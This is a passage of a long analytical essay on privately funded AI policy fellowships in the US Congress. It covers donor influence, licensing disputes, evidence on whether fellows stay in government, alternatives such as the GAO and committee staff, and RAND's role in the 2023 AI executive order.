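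Open Philanthropy was open about selecting fellows differently from older programmes. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the same forum, the project's staff said they were "particularly excited to support fellows who share OP's focus" on the long-term effects of a few technologies. They expected fellows to have much the same experience as those at TechCongress or AAAS, and expected much of the programme's value to come from starting people on careers that would include time in government.

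For the second class, in 2022, Open Philanthropy dropped the word "longtermist" and asked for alignment with its priorities in "AI, biosecurity, and other global risks". The fellows in Bordelon's October article had probably all applied under one of these two calls, since nobody from a later class would have started work yet. The people who screened them used criteria that Open Philanthropy had published under its own name, even if it played no active part in the screening, as its spokesperson Mike Levine said.

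"Alignment" does not imply agreement on policy, since a person can fear a catastrophe from AI and still think that licensing is a bad idea or that export controls will fail. Any funder of specialists also looks for people who care about the subject, as a cancer charity would when choosing fellows. But the critics were complaining about priorities, and the 2021 call supports them on that narrower point because longtermism is a view about which problems matter most.

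The fellows were more varied than the call might suggest. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that their projects included fairness checks on AI tools, technology infrastructure in Africa, and biotechnology research in Russia. One had helped run the health department's free Covid test and mask programme. An unnamed person close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and that some were sceptical of both. The Examiner also found that some had published essays attacking the movement's apocalyptic arguments about AI or opposing heavy regulation.

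The essays are better evidence than the unnamed source's account, which relied on conversations at social events. But people who publish essays may not be typical, and without a survey of the fellows it is hard to say how common the dissenters were. Horizon's current selection process may well produce a wider range of views than Open Philanthropy's did, since Horizon's latest call has dropped this language.

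### What the public could find out

Another objection is that passing money through a nonprofit hides where it came from. Lazzaro made the strongest version of this charge with the word "covertly", which was wrong for the first class. Open Philanthropy announced on its website in 2021 that it would pay for fellows in Congress, who might help draft legislation. It later published a grant page with the total cost of the first class and each fellow's name and host. By August 2022, more than a year before Bordelon's article, anyone could read about the fellows' backgrounds online.

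Still, someone who met Heinrich's AI adviser would have seen a member of the senator's staff, and might never have thought to check a California foundation's website to find out about the funding. A company or campaign group whose bill the adviser was analysing had an obvious interest in knowing who paid the salary. Host offices could largely fix this by naming the funder wherever they list the fellow.

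The fellowship's funding became harder to trace once Horizon was running the program itself. Donors now give to Horizon, which pays the fellows, and Horizon's tax return becomes public well after the money arrives. Most of its 2024 revenue came through donor-advised funds, whose donors can stay anonymous. Horizon told the Examiner that its donors "span the ideological spectrum", and the filings are not detailed enough to confirm or refute this.

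The AAAS cohort was less transparent than Open Philanthropy's first class in one respect. Its 2023 announcement, carried by Knowledgespeak, credited "a consortium of foundations, corporations, and individuals" but did not specify how much the companies contributed. Bordelon reported the names and the 35 per cent figure.

Full disclosure would not satisfy Stretton, though. In 2023 the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had technology fellows in the offices of Representatives Barbara Lee and Bennie Thompson, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Although the sponsorships were public, Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation called the companies' logos "very problematic" and thought the arrangement was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, said they had no role in choosing the fellows or deciding where they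 were placed.

### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Some critics worried more about the fellows' influence on Congress's priorities than about who paid them. Some technology experts told Bordelon that the fellows could distract lawmakers from making rules against the biased, discriminatory or inaccurate AI systems already in use in 2023. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser on AI to the Federal Trade Commission, said that technology firms had often used their money to gain an unfair advantage.

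This could easily happen in a small office. If the only person who understands AI is worried about pathogens, most of the AI memos will be about pathogens. A hearing on one subject also takes time the committee could have spent on another, and Congress is willing to take up only a limited number of AI bills, whatever their subject.

However, a fellow could displace work on bias only if someone in the office was ready to do that work, and many offices had nobody. In those offices, a fellow interested in catastrophic risk might have added to the total attention AI received, and might even have helped with a colleague's bill on discrimination. Bordelon's December article includes no example of a bill or hearing on present harms that an office dropped because of a fellow. Such a loss would be hard to document, but without an example the argument rests on a general fear that catastrophic risk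 draws attention away from present harms.

The objection also applies more strongly to Open Philanthropy's fellows than to the six AAAS fellows. Open Philanthropy had told applicants that it cared about long-term risks, so its fellows could plausibly be expected to emphasise them. The companies that gave money to AAAS wanted different things from Congress, and AAAS recruited its fellows for their knowledge of AI in general.

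### Licensing and the largest companies

The argument over licensing linked the fear of distraction to the fear of corporate influence. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies how to audit AI systems, criticized licensing. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an account of the October report in the right-wing magazine The New American, quotes her as saying that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". In her view, the companies that benefited would include some in Open Philanthropy's own network.

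The mechanism is familiar from other industries. Suppose a licence requires $20 million of safety tests, security and legal work. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of that revenue. A start-up that has raised $50 million would have to spend 40 per cent of its money, and its investors might decide the licence is not worth pursuing.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the start-up would not need a licence. Most proposals targeted the most powerful models, so a law could apply only above a threshold that the richest companies alone reach, such as a set amount of computing power used in training. The full burden would then fall on the firms that Raji expected to benefit. Many of Open Philanthropy's grantees wanted rules that the industry opposed, as Levine had said during the British dispute.

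A threshold protects companies that intend to stay small. It does less for a company trying to catch up with OpenAI, which would face the full cost of a licence just as it became a serious competitor. Both sides could therefore be right, since licensing could burden the largest firms at first and later become a barrier to their challengers. The outcome would depend on details such as how long a licence takes to get and whether an established company can use its lawyers to delay a rival's application.

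The companies' behaviour gives mixed support to Raji's argument. Altman backed licensing in 2023, which fits it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023), Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, advised lawmakers to ask of every company suggestion, "What will it mean for their profits?"

Other large companies opposed rules for the most powerful models. By 2024 IBM and Meta were leading a loose lobbying campaign that included Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a forum post that quotes a Politico report. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, now wanted to know exactly what threat a law would stop. IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI had all helped fund the AAAS cohort, so its corporate donors disagreed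 about such rules.

Licensing might have hurt Meta and Nvidia even if it helped OpenAI, because Meta was giving its models away and Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build AI. Raji's argument is strongest as an account of what OpenAI stood to gain in 2023, and OpenAI's position has changed more than once since then. In early 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* contrasted OpenAI's lobbying with the time when Altman came to Washington to support broad regulation. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also backed Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against AI laws.

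### What the safeguards cover

Each programme has rules meant to protect its fellows from donor influence. The rules deal with different problems, and none of those below requires a programme to publish its donors' names.

| Programme | Rule | Objection it helps to meet | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | Take no money from companies | Conflict of interest | Foundations and other nonprofits can have policy aims |
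| TechCongress | Recruit people with a general interest in technology policy | Distraction from present harms | A generalist can still have strong views about AI |
| AAAS | Keep the AI companies out of selection and placement | Conflict of interest | Companies can pay for AI fellows and ignore other subjects |
| Horizon | Refuse donors who want particular policy outcomes | Conflict of interest | Donors may not reveal what they want |
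| Horizon | Let hosts direct the work | Conflict of interest | The choice of fellows |

TechCongress had the strictest rule on company money. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman paid for its start, but Moore told Bordelon that it had since cut its ties to the industry and now relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford Foundations. This rule fully addresses Stretton's bank example, but it would not exclude money from a funder like Open Philanthropy, because that money comes from a charitable foundation. Horizon itself has given money to TechCongress.

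Moore also treated it as "a red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. This is the best answer to the worry about distraction, because an aide who also expects to cover broadband, privacy and small business is less likely to turn every discussion towards a single risk. Such an aide will have less depth, however, and a committee drafting a law on advanced AI might prefer a specialist. TechCongress seems to have relaxed its position. In 2023 it avoided fellowships built around one technology, but it now has AI Security Fellows in federal agencies.

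Julia MacKenzie, the chief programme officer at AAAS, said that none of the AI companies could influence who became a fellow or which office they joined. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI all told Bordelon that they had stayed out of those decisions. Keeping companies out of the decisions stops them from placing a friendly employee with a powerful senator, which would be the worst form of conflict of interest.

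The rule could not keep the industry out of the decision to create the cohort. Mundie supplied the idea, much of the planning and the introductions to donors. AAAS places more than 270 scientists and engineers a year, mostly with money from the federal government, foundations and nonprofits. In 2023, the five companies paid only for the AI cohort and not for this wider programme. A company can benefit from having more people in the Senate who know its products and terminology even if it doesn't choose the fellows, although those people may also be better at spotting its weaknesses.

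Horizon's rule against donors who want particular outcomes is sensible but hard to enforce, because a donor who plans to influence a bill can truthfully say that government needs more technical talent. Open Philanthropy's case was more awkward. Its general aims were public, but general aims are different from a demand for a vote on a particular bill, so Horizon could accept the money without breaking its rule. Critics could still say that the funder had picked a pool of people likely to share its concerns.

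Stronger rules would combine TechCongress's ban on company money with AAAS's separation of donors from placement, and add a public list of donors for each fellow. They would still be imperfect, and probably expensive. TechCongress gave up a large source of funds, and AAAS might not have found the money for a specialist cohort within two months if it had refused company money.

### The dispute since 2023

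The complaints in 2023 came mostly from people who wanted tougher action on bias and corporate power. By 2025 conservatives were raising them too, with a different emphasis. The Examiner, a conservative outlet, focused on effective altruism and limits on chip sales to China. It found nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others at the White House and the Commerce and Defense Departments.

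That split counts against the idea that Horizon works for one party, as does the fact that the conservative Heritage Foundation has taken its fellows. Cause IQ has also listed as a Horizon board member Michael Kratsios, who was a technology official in the first Trump administration and became the White House science adviser in 2025. But each party is divided about AI, and a funder that cared only about catastrophic risk would want fellows in both parties' offices.

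The Examiner put more weight on personal connections. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. The think tank's founder, Jason Matheny, went on to run the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that has hosted Horizon fellows, and sat for a time on Horizon's advisory board. These overlaps make it easy for ideas and job offers to pass between the organisations. They are also common in small specialist fields, and in 2019 very few people in Washington worked on AI policy.

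Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since stopped running the fellowship that caused the dispute. Its *Technology Policy Fellowship* page now directs people who want to work on AI or biosecurity policy to its general career grants. Such a grant can help someone get a government job without the funder dealing with a host office.

The companies still reach congressional staff in other ways, including sponsored trips. The reporter David Moore found from House and Senate travel disclosures that aides went on sponsored trips in August 2025 that included conferences and company tours with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX (*Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break*, 2025). In 2026, while Congress was preparing a federal AI bill, a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin. There they met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung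 and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws, according to Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026).

A fellow has a year to affect a bill, while a trip lasts only a few days. On the trip, however, the sponsors' lobbyists could make their case to the aides in person, which AAAS and Horizon say their donors may not do through a fellowship. The aides in Austin were on the public payroll but still took an industry-funded trip. They included staff for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force and for an important AI subcommittee.

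## What remains when the fellowship ends

Most people who finish a Horizon or TechCongress fellowship seem to stay in some kind of public-interest work. It is much harder to tell how many stay in government, because the two programmes count different jobs and neither compares its fellows with similar people who never held a fellowship.

### What the programmes count

When Horizon had placed just over 50 people, Founders Pledge reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon later put the share at more than 90 per cent, both in the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* notice, which counted "dozens of alumni", and in the 2027 call that Binghamton University published. With so few alumni, a handful of people leaving the field would account for the drop.

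Horizon's 90 per cent figure covers full-time jobs in "policy and government". Someone who spends the fellowship at a think tank and then takes a permanent job there presumably counts, without ever having worked for the government. A job on an AI company's policy team might count too.

TechCongress has used "two-thirds" for three different groups. In 2023 Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of fellows would like to stay in Congress but just under a third were able to, which he blamed on a "resource crunch". In 2026 he told Roll Call that two-thirds moved into public service and nonprofits. In an undated job advert, TechCongress says "over two-thirds" stay in the public sector, a term that normally excludes nonprofits.

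The choice of definition affects how someone like Victoria Houed is counted. After her year in the Speaker's office, she went to the Commerce Department to work on AI policy, and in 2025 she helped start the Recoding America Fund, a nonprofit that tries to make government more effective. Both jobs fit the definition Moore used in 2026, but only the first was in the public sector, and neither was in Congress.

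TechCongress's own headcount is more useful than any of these fractions. By December 2025, 35 of the 130 fellows it had placed, or 27 per cent, had become full-time congressional staff. Five of them had just finished their fellowships. If all five came from the class of 14 that started in January 2025, 36 per cent of that class stayed in Congress. Not all of them stayed with their hosts. Connor Sandagata, for instance, left Senator Rounds's office for a job with Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming. The 35 seem to include everyone who ever took a staff job, so some may have left Congress since.

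AAAS has far more alumni but gives no comparable rate. It says only that "many remain in the policy arena" in its *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026), a press notice for fellows to adapt. Its alumni page gives 76 per cent as the share who "continued to advocate for specific policy", which a professor could do without leaving the university.

Fellows also wanted this kind of work before they applied. Horizon advertises its fellowship as a way to launch a career in public service, so the programme would probably have a high retention rate even if it changed nobody's plans. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former Horizon fellows, who all felt the programme had influenced their decision to enter public service. But Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the programme's effect on their careers.

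### The same hundred fellows under each definition

The table applies each programme's figures to 100 imaginary fellows. The last column lists the assumptions.

| What the programme counts | Fellows counted | Of these, in Congress | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress, 2023: wants to stay in Congress | 67 | 32 | "Just under a third" means a third of all fellows |
| The same, read differently | 67 | 21 | "Just under a third" means a third of those who want to stay |
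| TechCongress, 2025: became congressional staff | 27 | 27 | All of them are still there |
| TechCongress, 2026: public service or a nonprofit | 67 | 27 | The 2025 headcount still applies |
| Horizon, 2026: policy or government | 90 | 4 to 12 | See below |

Horizon does not publish the number of alumni who work in Congress, so that row needs more guesswork. Two of the 15 fellows in its first class started in Congress. At that rate, about 13 of every 100 fellows would start there. Four would remain if they stayed at TechCongress's rate of 27 per cent, and 12 if 90 per cent stayed. Both estimates assume that nobody moves into Congress from a think tank or an agency, though some fellows surely do.

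On these assumptions, the programme with the 90 per cent rate leaves fewer people in Congress than the one with the 67 per cent rate, mostly because Horizon sends many of its fellows elsewhere to begin with. The rates don't show which programme is better at keeping people in government.

### Evaluations with a comparison group

To find out whether a fellowship changes careers, an evaluator needs to know what similar people did without one. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) compares fellows from four American public-sector programmes with finalists who did not get an offer or a placement. The programmes were the now-closed Presidential Management Fellows programme, Foster America, Govern For America and the Public Rights Project. The study used public online profiles to follow the careers of 2,141 people from 17 cohorts.

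The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose that 10 per cent of each group had worked in government before applying, and 70 per cent of the fellows and 40 per cent of the finalists did afterwards. The fellows' share would have risen by 60 percentage points and the finalists' by 30, so the estimated effect of the fellowship would be 30 points.

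Those numbers are invented, but Linos and colleagues also found a 30-point gap in the year right after the fellowship. The gap then shrank, though it was still statistically significant eight years after the programme began. The finalists were more likely than the fellows to work in universities, professional services or private companies.

The method controls for lasting differences between the two groups, but it cannot fully correct for agencies having picked the finalists who were about to commit to a government career anyway.

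The result may also be too optimistic for fellows in Congress. Some of the programmes in the study let an agency hire a fellow directly at the end, while a congressional office has to find a new salary in its budget. None of the four programmes specialises in placing technologists.

Two earlier studies looked at the Rappaport fellowship, which pays graduate students in Greater Boston to work in public-sector jobs. *The Impact of the Rappaport Public Policy Fellows Program* (2011) found that fellows were about 14 percentage points more likely than other finalists to work in the public sector, with the caveat that the finalists might not be a perfect comparison group. Liebman, Poftak and colleagues (2015) repeated the comparison with 141 former fellows and 131 runners-up, and found that 34 per cent of the fellows worked in the public sector, compared with 22.1 per cent of the runners-up.

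These three studies make it likely that fellowships bring more people into government or keep them there longer. They also show that a raw retention rate can mislead. Two-thirds of the Rappaport fellows were working outside the public sector, even though the programme seems to have had a positive effect.

### Evaluations of science and technology fellowships

The evaluations closest to Horizon and TechCongress have weaker designs. None of the four below had a comparison group.

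- Sarah Schacht traced 438 alumni of Code for America, Fuse Corps and the Presidential Innovation Fellows, three programmes that bring technologists into government. Only 76 of them, or 17 per cent, were still working in government two jobs after the fellowship, according to FEDmanager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*. Schacht relied on LinkedIn, public CVs and what alumni reported, and a surprising number of people had left no trace online.
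- USAID's *2018-2022 Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report* covers 133 AAAS fellows at the American foreign aid agency. Programme managers surveyed the fellows and visited each office, where they spoke to the supervisor and the fellow separately. The feedback was very positive, but the people collecting it also ran the programme.
- *Early Career Outcomes of Embedded Research Fellows* tracked 87 alumni of a Canadian programme that places researchers in health organisations. Universities employed 37 per cent of them and the public sector 29 per cent. Adding those in nonprofits, healthcare delivery and research on it would raise the second figure to 55 per cent, so a programme could honestly advertise either number.
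- Shorr (2018), in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, interviewed ten TechCongress fellows and seven supervisors. Shorr worked with Moore and did not look for weaknesses as a typical evaluator would.

Schacht's 17 per cent is the most sobering of these results. It is far below TechCongress's two-thirds partly because Schacht counted only government jobs and checked later in people's careers. Schacht also suggested two reasons for leaving that programmes could address. Fellows often start looking for a permanent post too late, when they should start six to eight months before the fellowship ends. Programmes also advertise the work as a short "tour of duty", which may attract people who never planned to stay.

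Shorr's interviews are more useful on what fellows do than on their later careers. Seven of the ten had worked on letters and six on hearings, but only two on bills. Fellows were especially good in meetings with lobbyists and other visitors, because they could tell when a technical claim was nonsense. This is some of the best support for Moore's argument about resisting special interests, though it comes from people with good reason to think well of the programme.

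### Moves to AI companies

None of the programmes' figures counts alumni who join AI companies separately. TechCongress's two-thirds figure leaves a third of alumni who did something else, but they could be professors or software engineers as easily as lobbyists.

People with government experience do move to AI companies. In June 2026 Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a team on its policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Ball was a government adviser and apparently not a placement fellow, but a former fellow who knows how a committee works could be useful to a company for the same reason. Senator Blumenthal's fellow had made the opposite move, from OpenAI to Congress.

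About 20 per cent of the fellows in Schacht's study became vendors to the government within two years. Schacht recommended a cooling-off period before former fellows could sell to the government. A similar rule for AI policy fellows would need to cover jobs with companies affected by the bills they had worked on, and it could deter applicants from industry who might want to return to it.

Linos and colleagues found that finalists who missed out on a fellowship were 6 percentage points more likely than fellows to end up in private-sector jobs such as software or banking. This is a little reassuring, since it means that in those four programmes, at least, the fellowship was not mainly a route into business.

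### The turnover criticism

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute objects that fellows typically leave within a year or two, so Congress has little chance to build lasting knowledge of AI. "You're just bringing people in for a short term, and then they're rotating off," he told Bordelon, adding that this doesn't really address the problem.

Shorr's interviews partly support him. Supervisors said that fellows could take on serious work within a month or two, but people also described fellows as "hitting stride" after about a year, which is when a TechCongress fellowship normally ends. The next fellow then has to learn the office from the beginning. Some interviewees favoured extensions where both sides agreed.

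The usual defence of fellowships is that they recruit people who would not otherwise enter government, and that some of them stay. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Linos made both claims about the programmes in the study. The evidence for the first is mixed, because 57 per cent of the finalists who didn't get a fellowship also worked in government at some point. If the fellows would have behaved the same way, at most 43 per cent of them would never have entered government without the programme. The fellowship may have brought the rest in sooner or kept them longer.

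The proportion might be higher for AI specialists, who can earn far more elsewhere and often know little about government jobs. But it could be lower for Horizon, since its applicants have already decided they want to work in policy. Comparing Horizon's fellows with its rejected finalists would help settle this.

Some fellows build long careers in Congress. Ana Unruh Cohen held an AAAS fellowship in the House in 2001–02 and returned in 2025 as the Democratic staff director of its Natural Resources Committee (AAAS, 2025). Lizzie Hunsaker, a fellow in Congress in 2020–21, rose to become Senator Chris Coons's legislative director, according to AAAS's *2023 in Review*. AAAS picked these examples to celebrate, so they are not typical, but they show that a fellow can end up with much more authority than the fellowship gave them.

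TechCongress started 16 fellows in 2026. If 27 per cent of each class took staff jobs and stayed for four years, which is a guess, Congress would have roughly 17 former fellows on staff at any one time, or one for every 31 members. That is a real addition in such a small field, but most offices would still not have one.

Fellowships can also lead to new institutions. In 2020 TechCongress ran a one-off Congressional Digital Service Fellowship to help with the pandemic, and Congress created the House Digital Service as a result, according to *Tech & Public Policy Center Names Global and National AI Governance Leaders*, from Georgetown's McCourt School. The fellowship was probably not the only cause, since Moore described it in TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021) as a pilot for a proposal that the House leaders Steny Hoyer and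 Kevin McCarthy already supported. Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen had also used TechCongress as the model for a fellowship run jointly by Congress and the Defense Department.

Kosar is right that one-year placements are a poor substitute for permanent experts. But Zach Graves, who had criticised the company-sponsored fellowships, called TechCongress and AAAS a "really valuable kind of stopgap" while committees rebuild their expertise.

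### A new Office of Technology Assessment

Congress could rebuild its old technical office. Its final budget of $22 million a year would be about $45 million in today's money, but Graves told Transformer that an equivalent would now need closer to $100 million. That is about 19 times what Horizon spent in 2024, though still tiny beside the federal budget.

The money would buy a permanent body that answers to both parties. Its experts could work on a subject for a decade, but they would be less help with the day-to-day work of a congressional office. Germany kept its equivalent and had a parliamentary study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's launch. That is fast for a full assessment but far too slow for an aide who has to advise on an amendment this week. Graves also thinks a new body would have to adapt, because committees have less control over Congress than they did in the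 1990s.

Kosar thinks the main obstacle is political. Congress can fund its support agencies at whatever level it likes, but voters often assume it already has too many staff, and few members want to argue otherwise.

### The GAO's science team

The Government Accountability Office's science and technology team, which now has more than 100 people, already does some of OTA's old work. Gene Dodaro, then head of the agency, wrote in his Senate testimony that the team had given Congress over 90 technical consultations (Dodaro 2025). A consultation can be much quicker than a published report, so the team can do some of what a fellow does without joining a member's staff.

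Expanding this team would probably be easier than creating a new agency, but its funding is not secure. In 2025 House lawmakers tried and failed to cut the GAO's budget nearly in half, according to a news report on ArcaMax. MeriTalk reported that Dodaro had warned the GAO would lose at least 2,200 people, or 63 per cent of its workforce, and that the cut would reverse the effort to build up Congress's own scientific expertise.

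The House returned to the idea in 2026. On 30 April a subcommittee approved a $200 million cut, which would eliminate about 1,000 jobs, according to *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability* from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), where Stretton works. Even the larger $860 million budget GAO requested for 2027 would support 10.2 per cent fewer staff than it had at the end of fiscal 2024. Public funding avoids the problem of private donors, but it doesn't guarantee that the experts will still be there in five years.

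### Larger committee staffs

Hiring more committee staff would put expertise closest to the bills, and it need not cost much. For illustration, if ten House committees each hired two AI specialists at $150,000 a year, the salaries would total $3 million, less than Horizon spent in 2024.

Committee experts can stay for years, and they brief every member on their side of the committee. But they work for one party's members and may lose their jobs when control of the chamber changes. The House has also begun to hire technical experts for its AI Center. They help staff build software for congressional operations, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026). Their work could make offices more efficient, but their job doesn't include advising on AI laws.

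### Representative Moran's AI fellow

In October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran announced that he would hire an AI fellow himself, a cheaper approach. The fellow will join his personal staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027 and work only on AI, alongside the legislative aide who already covers it. Moran wants someone with a background in AI, policy research or national security, so the fellow may not be a technologist.

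Taxpayers will presumably pay the fellow's salary through Moran's office allowance, since Irwin mentions no outside funder. The median legislative assistant's salary is about 4 per cent of an average allowance, but an experienced AI researcher would probably want to be paid much more.

The post gives Moran help that his committees can't. He sits on Ways and Means, which handles tax, and on the Ethics Committee. He also sits on the select committee on China, which has staff who know about technology, but the committee cannot send a bill to the floor. In November he became a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a cross-party group of more than two dozen House members. Lau and colleagues say the caucus plans to help write AI bills, so his fellow could also help other offices.

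Direct hiring removes the outside donor but not necessarily the turnover. If the fellow serves for one two-year Congress and then leaves, Moran will have the same problem that Kosar sees in private fellowships. The job also depends on Moran's interest in AI and on his staying in office. Irwin reports that other members may follow his example, which would spread the expertise more widely but make each office pay for its own.

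### The change of majority in January 2027

Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. As the majority, they will choose most of the committees' AI experts, and many Republican aides will have to compete for fewer jobs.

Former fellows could gain or lose from this. Unruh Cohen already leads the Democratic staff at Natural Resources and would be well placed to run the majority's staff there. Rahul Hebbar, whom House Foreign Affairs hired under its Republican majority, may be in a weaker position. His knowledge of export controls would be just as useful to the committee in January, but the new chair would not have to keep him.

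Companies will be hiring at the same time. Nvidia has already been looking for Democratic lobbyists, according to Lau and colleagues, so the new committee chairs may have to compete with it for people who understand chips. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that technical talent was especially scarce "on the right", and Republicans are about to lose many of the committee jobs that might attract it. Moran's fellow will keep working whichever party runs the House, because members of the minority still choose their own personal staff.

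## Whether people or papers carried AI safety ideas into policy

Open Philanthropy funded fellows on the theory that research does little for policy until someone in government can use it. Many critics of the fellowships agree, which is why they care so much about who pays the fellows. Two policies from 2023 provide enough evidence to test this theory: a rule that AI companies report their largest models to the US government, and a plan to require those companies to get a licence.

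### The test

Whether people or papers carried an idea into a policy depends on whether removing the people or removing the research would have changed the policy more. In the first case, all the research still came out, but the people who pushed for the policy had worked elsewhere. In the second, those people were in place, but nobody had done the research.

The question of whether people or research mattered more sometimes has no answer. Suppose a rule had a 40 per cent chance of adoption with both the people and the research, and a 10 per cent chance if either was missing. Removing either would eliminate the entire gain of 30 percentage points, so neither did more than the other.

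"People" can also mean a fellow in a senator's office, a think tank researcher who knows the senator's staff, or a presidential adviser. The claim that people carried AI safety ideas into policy could be true of advisers but not of fellows.

### Direct use and slow change

Since the 1970s, social scientists have studied how officials use research. The sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished direct use, in which a finding helps an official make a particular decision, from a slower process she called enlightenment. In enlightenment, ideas from many studies spread among officials and gradually change how they see a problem. The officials often don't remember where the ideas came from. Officials also cite research to defend decisions they have already made.

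Officials can use research directly, for example by copying a technical threshold from a paper into a rule. Research can also gradually change how they see a problem, as when a senator comes to think of AI chips as a security matter after years of articles and hearings. Gradual change leaves far fewer traces in documents than direct use, so a search for traces will miss some of the influence of papers. But without traces, it is also easy to claim that an idea was already widespread when nobody can check.

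### Who argues for what

Travis Moore of TechCongress argues for placing people inside Congress. Congress is the first branch of government, he told Roll Call, and "that expertise needs to live in-house". His argument is strongest when an office needs an answer the same day. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, dislikes Open Philanthropy's influence but agrees that it works through people. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he compared Open Philanthropy's network with that of former Google head Eric Schmidt and described a playbook of "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding".

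The RAND Corporation's history is good evidence that research can influence policy. Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* recounts how RAND researchers helped define American nuclear strategy and developed the basics of game theory between 1945 and 1960. An adviser can't recommend an option that nobody has thought of, and a good idea can reach offices that never had a fellow. But RAND began as a research arm of the Air Force, so its researchers already had a powerful reader, and their success is evidence for personal access as well as for papers.

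Compute governance, the idea that a government can regulate AI by monitoring the chips used to train it, is an example from AI policy. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* describes hardware as a uniquely promising point of control and refers to OpenAI researchers in 2020, three years before Congress took much interest.

In March 2023, Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, gave senators eight recommendations in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023). One was to consider tracking advanced AI hardware, and another was to bring AI experts from companies into government through short-term and part-time appointments. Research can supply a policy option, and someone who understands it can adapt it when an official needs it.

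### What would count as evidence

Four kinds of evidence could help to separate these explanations.

- Shared text can link a paper to a bill, although both may have drawn on a third source. An odd phrase or an unusual legal device is better evidence than a common idea.
- Dated drafts can show when an idea entered a policy and who was working on it then.
- Officials can explain why they chose something. They may forget, or have reasons to share or deny credit, but an explanation given at the time is valuable. Burnham's quotation from the AI Security Institute's letter is a rare example.
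- Offices with a fellow can be compared with similar offices without one.

An evaluator could make that last comparison with offices that offered a fellow a place but were turned down. There should be plenty, since many offices compete for each fellow. The evaluator could then count each group's AI bills, letters and hearings. Fellows may choose the offices that are already most active, which would exaggerate the fellows' effect, but the result would still be far better than anything now available. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

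A fellow's presence while an office worked on a policy, as in the Banks and Blumenthal cases, doesn't meet any of these standards.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.2 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about their most powerful models, including how they trained and protected them and how the models did in safety tests. The rules initially covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA (Federal Register, 2023).

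Two people at RAND, Matheny and the senior information scientist Jeff Alstott, had argued for something similar. Both had worked in the White House. Matheny held senior posts there on technology and national security from March 2021 to June 2022, and Alstott had worked for the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In April and May 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion on AI and biosecurity work. RAND said the money did not influence its recommendations.

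The public part of the sequence is easy to follow.

- 8 March 2023: Matheny suggests that the government consider tracking where advanced AI hardware goes and what people do with it.
- 22 June: Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, asks a House committee to make companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs above 10^26 operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
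- 19 September: Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, gives a Senate subcommittee six recommendations, with the same threshold for training.
- Late October: Matheny tells an internal RAND meeting that its analyses "informed new export controls and a key executive action", which he expects the following week, according to the Washington Examiner.
- 30 October: Biden signs the order.

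Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, later claimed in a letter to Matheny that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The texts of the order and the recommendations support a weaker claim.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners report clusters of over 10,000 chips, secure them and check who uses them for very large jobs | Owners report clusters above a much higher threshold; Commerce proposes a rule on foreign customers of cloud companies | Partial |
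| Make developers protect models above 10^26 operations from theft | Developers report how they protect them | Same threshold, weaker duty |
| Require independent assessment, and possibly hold back unsafe models | Developers report the results of their tests | Weak |
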